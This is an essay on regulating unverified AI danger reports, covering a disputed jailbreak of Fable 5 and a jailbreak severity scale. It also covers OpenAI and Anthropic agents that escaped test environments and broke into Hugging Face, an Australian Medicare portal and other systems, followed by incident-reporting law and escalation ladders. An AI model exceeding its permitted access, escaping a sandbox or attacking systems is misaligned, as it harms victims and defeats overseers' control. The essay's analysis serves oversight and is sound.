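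Anonymity hides a person's record and interests, but officials can still check whether the person has inside access by asking about things only an insider would know. The AI Office's whistleblower tool allows this by letting anonymous insiders answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Office's public complaints tool requires people to identify themselves, and it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate channel takes complaints about those developers from companies that build on their models. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak fits none of these three channels well.

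A dispute from the week of Fable 5's launch shows how to assess the claim itself. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots as proof of having bypassed the model's safeguards. They appeared to show useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

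All of this rests on the conflicting accounts of the developer and the hacker, but outsiders could check parts of it. Anyone with the screenshots can search online to see whether the information was already public. It is harder to establish which model wrote an answer, because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and a user could easily mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's. Anthropic's logs should show which model answered, so a regulator with the power to demand them would not have to rely on either side's account.

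Someone also has to reproduce the result. For that, the report should include the exact prompts, the date, the model version and the number of failed attempts. A technique that works once in a thousand tries is a different problem from one that works every time, although an attacker who can automate the attempts may still find it useful. Developers often fix a reported jailbreak quickly, and a failed rerun after the fix is very little evidence about whether the jailbreak worked before. A regulator should therefore immediately ask the developer to preserve the old version with its old safeguards. This is practical, since CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5.

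Testers should try the reported task with weaker models and ordinary software. If those work equally well, even a true report may give little reason to restrict the model.

### The proposed severity scale

Governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, Anthropic wrote on the day the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. In a later post, Anthropic published an early draft of one part of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

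- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output full of errors scores lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to sort it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
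- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the other three axes are not scored. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if an attacker could combine it with other findings.

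Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model's discovery of Log4Shell would have been serious at a time when no other tool could find it, but the same discovery today is CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

One objection to the scale is that Anthropic, a developer, wrote it, and its most important rule matches Anthropic's defence in a recent dispute. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, Amazon's finding shows no capability gain and is automatically rated CJS-0. Whoever picks the comparison models and decides what counts as "the same" output can largely determine the rating, and at present that is likely to be the developer.

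This doesn't make the rule wrong, because a government gains little by taking one model offline if attackers can get the same help from another. Security specialists with no stake in Anthropic made much the same point in June. The scale is also harder to tailor to one company when Amazon, Microsoft and Google are involved, although all of them have an interest in avoiding recalls. Government testers could answer most of the objection by choosing the comparison models and doing the scoring themselves.

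Measuring every jailbreak against what is already available has another weakness. If five developers each release a model that can write excellent ransomware once jailbroken, each jailbreak scores zero because the other four models can do the same. That score fairly indicates whether suspending one of the five would help, but it is badly misleading about whether the industry as a whole has become dangerous.

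The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to grade a report about nerve agents or about an incident that a developer has kept quiet. It measures how serious a jailbreak would be if the report were accurate, but not how likely the report is to be accurate.

### What a test result is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an initial estimate with a new piece of evidence. Suppose a regulator receives a report that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and thinks from the source and the details that there is a 5% chance that it is true. A government laboratory has a test that correctly flags 90% of models with the capability, but also wrongly flags 7% of models without it. These numbers are invented. If the test is positive, the probability that the model has the capability is

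$$P(\text{real} \mid +) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.07} = \frac{0.045}{0.1115} \approx 40\%.$$

Many people expect a figure near 90%. It helps to imagine 10,000 such reports. Of these, 500 are true and the test flags 450 of them. The other 9,500 are false, but the test still flags 665. So the regulator has 1,115 positive results, and fewer than half come from dangerous models. If the test is negative, the probability is

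$$P(\text{real} \mid -) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.93} = \frac{0.005}{0.8885} \approx 0.6\%.$$

A positive result has made the claim eight times as probable. That is easily enough to give a regulator reason to suspect it is true, and probably enough to justify demanding the developer's records, but not enough to find that the claim is more likely true than not. The probability a regulator should require before restricting a model depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model and from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted.

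The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the regulator had begun at 20%, because an engineer with good access supplied the report, the same positive result would have given about 76%. If it had begun at 1%, because the report was an anonymous post, the result would have been about 11%. This is why it helps to grade sources carefully before testing. The starting figure is also the weakest part of the calculation, since regulators have few past reports to show how often such claims prove true. A careful regulator would try several starting figures to see whether the decision changes.

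A second positive test would raise the 40% to about 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but often they won't be. If two laboratories use the same questions and the same lenient grading, both can make the same mistake, so the second result adds much less evidence. Testing with a different method provides more evidence than repeating the same test.

The 0.6% probability after a negative result may also be wrong. It is correct only if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, including those whose abilities appear only after clever prompting or further training. If the test catches only half of them, the probability after a negative result is about 2.8%, nearly five times as high. The laboratory may have no way to know which figure applies.

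### Who has to prove what

When the evidence stays inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. One view is that a regulator should have to prove a model is dangerous before restricting it, and the other is that the developer should have to rule out the danger before offering the model to anyone.

People who put the burden of proof on the regulator point out that every capable model has undiscovered weaknesses, so if suspicion were enough, an official could suspend any model at any time and could single out a developer that had annoyed the government. A suspension also takes a useful product away from users immediately, even though the danger may not exist. And a developer can't properly answer an accusation without knowing what it is, which was part of Anthropic's complaint in June.

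People who think the developer should bear the burden of proof point out that it built the model, profits from it and holds nearly all the evidence. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer has a reason to test less, because the results could be used against it. Some harms also can't be reversed, so proof may come too late, as it would if the first solid evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon were an attack.

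Developers have applied the second rule to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability, a level in the company's risk framework that calls for extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

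These examples are decent evidence that the rule is workable, but weaker evidence that developers would accept it from a regulator, because each company wrote its own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what action would follow.

The main objection to a duty to rule out danger is that nobody can prove a danger is absent. Taken literally, such a duty would keep every frontier model off the market. The White House came close to imposing one in June, when it reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If every model fails a test, officials can choose which developers to enforce it against.

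Defenders of the rule reply that "rule out" can mean reaching a stated level of confidence against a stated kind of attacker, rather than certainty. If 300 independent attempts by one method all fail, for example, testers can be 95% confident that the method works less than about 1% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. They can also test easier skills that a dangerous task depends on. A model that can't find simple software flaws, even with expert help, is very unlikely to break into a well-defended bank's network.

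The reply works well for weak models but less well for strong ones. Once a model passes all the easier tests, testers lose their best argument that it can't do the hard task, and the 1% limit applies only to the method they tried. "Cannot rule out" may then be true of every leading model, in which case it no longer helps a regulator tell them apart. It can still justify a precaution that applies to all of them, such as stronger safeguards or tighter access controls, which is roughly how the developers have used it. But it is a poor reason to take one model offline while others with the same finding stay on sale.

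Much of the disagreement goes away if the burden of proof shifts as a case proceeds. The regulator should first have to name a specific danger and explain why it suspects it. The developer should then have to respond with logs, test results and access to the model, which only it can provide. If it refuses, the regulator may reasonably treat the refusal as a sign that the report is true. If it cooperates and the evidence is still unclear, the original disagreement remains. A regulator that wants to keep the model offline should then have to show why further testing or a stronger safeguard would not be enough.

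## Safety failures that a developer has not disclosed

A regulator needs some reason to demand a developer's logs. Most of the evidence of a hidden failure stays inside the company, so somebody has to disclose it or at least tell the regulator where to look.

### How a failure comes to light

Developers sometimes report their own failures, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Several of OpenAI's failures in 2026 became known in other ways.

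The victims of a safety failure are sometimes the first to notice it. Hugging Face detected and announced the July attack on its systems before it knew whose models were responsible. A victim can describe the damage but usually needs the developer's records to learn the cause.

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published their findings and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident itself.

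A week later, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit, so that claim remained unverified.

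Journalists can report what a company's statement leaves out. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Regulators use such stories too. State attorneys general cited a Reuters article based on unnamed sources in a letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

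Employees are the most likely to know when staff noticed a failure and whom they told, but they may lose their jobs for reporting it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer who discovers a failure but has no safety role would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

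The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it acted for another reason. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

### The Hugging Face breach

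OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI became aware of the intrusion only after that announcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

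The attack was publicly disclosed two days after it was detected, which is fast, but OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to respond. In August it acknowledged that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. A regulator who had heard about the May finding could have asked questions more than six weeks before the attack, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that OpenAI knew about the attack and hid it.

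Commission officials said that OpenAI had briefed them before making a public disclosure, and that Anthropic had done the same after similar incidents of its own, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office later judged the documents volunteered by both companies to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October the Commission had still not found a breach or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

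US House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in a letter of 4 August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states criticised the company for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

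### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the other breach. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the events after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach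 nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI deserves some credit for investigating, and for reporting a breach that the government's own monitoring had missed. But its email described a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else who found that weakness could have used it while OpenAI investigated. A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the weakness, and OpenAI could have sent the full account later.

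Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce, which will consider whether the breach involved a crime, and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

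On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of the correspondence in parliament at a senator's request. In the messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What developers have to report

The AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain incidents. The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, which defines a reportable incident the same way as the other two state laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For the act, the table gives the deadline, recipient and penalties that the governor's office announced when she signed it in December 2025.

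| | AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident", with the same definition |
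| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
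| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed all of it, and the Commission uses it to judge whether signatories comply with the Act.

The state laws are less strict than they look because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic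 risk.

The Hugging Face breach probably doesn't meet the last condition, since it injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. It is also unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and reports are meant to start that investigation. They would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. This would produce many more reports, but the law could keep most of them short.

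On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare one. It fits the wiki incident much less well, because the reports do not describe agents taking anything confidential there. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to pass the change.

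In Europe the main dispute is about testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a contained test and attacks a real company. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market.

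The Commission's reading is easier to defend for this breach than it would be for one involving only unreleased models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and OpenAI described only the research model as "prerelease". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI can't rely on the exemption for everything that happened. However, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even unreleased models may fall under the Act.

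OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but accounts conflict on whether it reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report but refused to say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The code sets no obvious deadline for such a case, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm.

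Clear deadlines would have mattered in the Medicare case. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, a five-day limit on 17 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia two weeks after the last of these dates. But a report under any of the laws in the table would have gone to authorities in California, New York or Brussels. None of those laws clearly requires the developer to warn a foreign victim.

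### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke this rule when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under the company's framework, this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident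 it had complied with the law.

OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the framework ambiguous.

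The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the allegation.

The Midas Project did not need an inside source because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with what the company published about the model. An investigator could also ask how staff understood the disputed wording before the release. If they read it as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's later explanation would look like an excuse. If internal documents already contained the narrower reading, the company would have a good defence, although it should still have corrected the published text. A law that lets developers write their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones, unless regulators hold the vagueness against them.

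### When silence counts against a developer

A developer's silence is evidence of a hidden failure only if a developer with nothing to hide would probably have spoken. When no law requires a report, most companies keep quiet about minor failures, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from their silence. If the law requires developers to report a failure, not reporting it is itself a breach, but the regulator must still show that the failure happened and that the developer knew about it.

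Refusing a direct request is more suspicious. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Northmoor, the invented developer, has hidden a failure, and asks for its logs. Suppose also that 60% of developers with a failure to hide would refuse, and 15% of the others would refuse anyway to protect customers or trade secrets. If Northmoor refuses, the probability is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 50\%.$$

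The regulator can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. If the regulator offers to inspect the logs confidentially at Northmoor's office, with customers' names removed, and only 3% of honest developers would still refuse, a refusal by Northmoor raises the probability to about 83%.

American law allows this kind of reasoning, called an adverse inference, within limits. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court let a prison disciplinary board hold an inmate's silence against him, but under the prison's rules silence alone could not justify punishment. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. In anti-dumping cases, the Commerce Department may choose facts unfavourable to a company that fails to cooperate to the best of its ability. This trade rule gives the department no such power over AI developers.

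EU law gives companies somewhat more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, but that the Commission cannot force it to admit an infringement. A developer could probably rely on the same principle if the AI Office asked it to admit breaking the AI Act. The developer could not use this principle to withhold the logs, and the Office can fine it for withholding them.

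A regulator should also infer only what the missing evidence could have shown. If Northmoor withholds the records of who used a jailbreak, a regulator may reasonably assume that someone used it, but not that the model can design a nerve agent, because the records would not have shown that. If the logs have disappeared, the regulator should find out why. American federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party responsible meant to deprive its opponent of them.

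### Does a harsh response teach companies to hide failures?

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, worries that companies will hide vulnerabilities because they expect a report to automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown, which he considers the worst outcome. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes him as calling for policies that maximise rapid disclosure. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem while reporting is mostly voluntary, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

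OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. Its disclosure in July brought a letter from 15 states and formal questions from the EU. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, said that people shouldn't celebrate OpenAI for telling them about the breach and that he would celebrate when it stopped putting his life at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

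Yet the reaction did not stop other disclosures. Within days, Anthropic had checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI's review led to the notice to Australia. The alarm over Hugging Face may even have encouraged companies to look for such incidents. But nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that remain undisclosed.

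A simple calculation shows what a regulator can change. Let $D$ be what disclosure costs the developer, $p$ the chance that the failure will come out anyway, and $C$ the cost to the developer if it does. A developer that cares only about money discloses when

$$D < pC.$$

Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so the probability $p$ that OpenAI's failure would come out without its disclosure was high, and OpenAI gained little by waiting. The Medicare breach had gone unnoticed for months, so $p$ was much lower. Whistleblowers and outside researchers raise $p$, which is one reason to protect them.

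Leniency lowers $D$. Competition authorities use it against cartels, where the first member to confess can escape a fine altogether. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the violation stays on record. An AI regulator could similarly waive or reduce fines for developers that report promptly, preserve their logs and fix the cause.

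Such leniency should not cover deliberate violations or prevent victims from claiming compensation. The regulator also can't promise that a model will stay online. If a developer reports that its model is helping people attack hospitals, the regulator may have to restrict the model however honest the developer has been. The developer will experience this as a punishment, so the regulator should explain that the danger is the reason for the restriction and lift it when the danger has passed.

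Heavier penalties for concealment raise $C$. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million looks like a weak deterrent. If a developer thinks a hidden failure has a 50% chance of coming out, one fine adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of hiding it, and a serious investigation could easily cost more than that. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Individuals can be liable too. In 2022, an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach.

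Penalties for concealment apply only to failures a company knows about. If the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a failure, a developer that never checks its logs never has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may also skip risk assessments or do them badly if the results create a duty to report, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. A duty to monitor test runs would likewise stop developers from benefiting by not looking for failures, and a regulator could check compliance without first proving that something had gone wrong.

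## How an escalation ladder works

An escalation ladder ranks a regulator's measures from mild to severe and states the conditions for moving up and down. A regulator that can question or fine a developer, and test or restrict its model, can use the ladder to decide what to do first. In the best-known approach, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the regulator begins with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the firm does not cooperate, and returns to milder ones when it does.

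### Why start with persuasion?

Regulators and scholars had long argued over whether firms obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to comply. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes. Some managers cared only about money. Others took expensive measures because the law required them, even when they ran almost no risk of a penalty. Many behaved either way, depending on the day and on how the inspector treated them.

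Firms that want to cheat will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes will insult managers who meant to comply and teach them to look for loopholes. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from an American official who ran wartime price controls: 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would probably obey if the threat to the 5% was credible.

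Their sample ladder starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally permanent revocation of the licence. They draw it as a pyramid because the regulator should use the lower steps far more often than the higher ones.

### The threat behind the mild steps

The case for this strategy also rests on a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. Each year in the game, a polluting factory complies or evades, and the regulator enforces the rules either flexibly or strictly. The table gives the factory's costs and the sulphur it removes.

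| | Flexible enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Factory evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

In any single year, the factory saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes 25 more tons by enforcing strictly, whatever the factory does. If both follow these incentives, 75 tons are removed and the factory spends $3 million, although 100 tons could have been removed for $2 million.

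This changes when the regulator and the factory deal with each other every year. The regulator can play tit-for-tat, starting flexibly and then responding in kind to what the factory did the year before. Evading now saves the factory $1 million but costs it an extra $2 million next year.

More generally, let $c$ be what a firm saves by refusing a request, $F$ the cost of the sanction that follows, and $q$ the probability, in the firm's view, that the regulator will impose it. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one. A firm that cares only about money cooperates when

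$$c < \delta q F.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the factory complies only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 56%. Suppose the regulator's only sanction is to revoke a licence worth $50 million, and the factory puts the chance of that at 1%. The expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 0.45$ million dollars, so the factory evades. A $5 million fine that the factory considers 40% likely gives an expected loss of $1.8 million, so it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite make the same point about a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The regulator can't use that power for ordinary offences, so stations have little reason to fear it.

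The severe sanction still matters because it gives developers a reason to comply with the milder steps. A developer loses almost nothing by ignoring a letter that asks for its logs, and it might ignore a small fine too. But if continued refusal leads to larger fines and eventually to a suspension, answering the letter is the developer's best option, and the regulator doesn't have to impose the suspension.

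This works only if the sanction depends on what the firm does. If a cooperative firm faces the same sanction with probability $r$, the condition becomes

$$c < \delta (q - r) F.$$

When $r$ is close to $q$, the firm has no reason to cooperate, however severe the sanction.

The repeated game fits frontier AI fairly well, since a handful of developers deal repeatedly with the same few authorities. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that this familiarity also helps firms win over or corrupt their regulators. They propose giving a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. An AI regulator would have to vet such a group before showing it a working jailbreak.

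### Seven steps for an unverified danger

In the original ladder, a regulator responds to a firm's conduct. A regulator with an unverified report also has to respond to what it learns about the model, because a developer's cooperation doesn't reliably show whether its model is dangerous. The table adapts the ladder to cover both. Its durations are rough suggestions because regulators have handled too few of these cases to have a settled practice.

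| Step | Evidence needed | Usual duration | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal inquiry | A claim specific enough to check | 1–3 days | The developer doesn't answer, or the claim remains plausible | The answer explains the claim and checks out; the case closes |
| Preservation of evidence | The same, plus a risk of losing logs or a model version | Until the case closes | The developer has deleted or altered records | The regulator has secure copies |
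| Formal information request | Reason to suspect | 1–2 weeks | The records support the claim, or the developer refuses | The records contradict the claim |
| Independent test | Reason to suspect, and a question that records can't settle | Up to a week for a first comparison, 2–6 weeks for a full test | Testers reproduce the result and weaker models can't match it | Weaker models do equally well, or thorough attempts fail |
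| Conditions on use | Reasonable grounds | 30 days, renewable | Users get round the conditions, or the danger proves wider | A new safeguard passes an independent test |
| Temporary suspension | Reasonable grounds to expect severe harm that conditions wouldn't prevent | 14 days, renewable | Tests confirm the danger and no repair works | Conditions or a repair would contain the danger |
| Withdrawal | A substantiated finding, after the developer has answered | Indefinite, with a review every six months | There is no higher step | A changed model or safeguard passes an independent test |

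The steps can overlap. In the invented case of Northmoor, whose engineer handed over a summary saying that its model Heron had produced a route to a nerve agent, the regulator would phone the company and, on the same day, order it to keep its logs. Suppose the logs arrive a week later and contain that output. The regulator now has reasonable grounds, so it limits Heron's chemistry answers to vetted laboratories while government chemists test the route. The limit ends if the route doesn't work; otherwise it stays until Northmoor has a filter that testers can't easily get past. Heron remains available to everyone for other purposes throughout.

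Deadlines matter because a firm that negotiates over compliance gains by stalling. If it misses a deadline without a good reason, the case should move up the ladder automatically. But a developer that refuses to hand over records should normally be fined for refusing. The refusal justifies restricting the model only to the extent that it makes the reported danger more likely to be real.

Regulators also need rules for stepping down, or a temporary restriction may last because no official wants to be blamed for lifting it. The regulator should state what evidence would end each restriction, and the restriction should expire unless the regulator renews it with reasons. A case can also drop several steps at once. If ordinary software can do everything the report describes, the regulator should close the case.

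After a model is withdrawn, the regulator still has to decide whether it should be destroyed or stored. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how law can halt AI agents, discusses orders to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete models it had built with users' face data and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. An outsider can't readily check such a statement, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. Deletion also destroys evidence and can't be undone if the report turns out to be false. Storing the withdrawn model securely is usually better.

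### When there is no time to climb

An escalation ladder seems useless against a danger that is fast and irreversible. It assumes that the regulator and the developer will deal with each other again, and the threat of a later fine does nothing to stop an attack that is already under way. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, the answer to a two-week information request will arrive after the copies can no longer be recalled.

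Part of the reply is that a regulator can run the early steps in parallel, within hours if necessary. It can also skip steps. It should be able to go straight to a suspension, or order a delay in publishing weights, when all of the following are true:

- The report describes a specific and severe harm that nobody could reverse.
- The harm could plausibly happen before the next milder step would be complete.
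- No narrower measure, such as blocking one kind of request, would contain the danger in the meantime.
- The regulator has at least reason to suspect the danger, from facts that it can write down.

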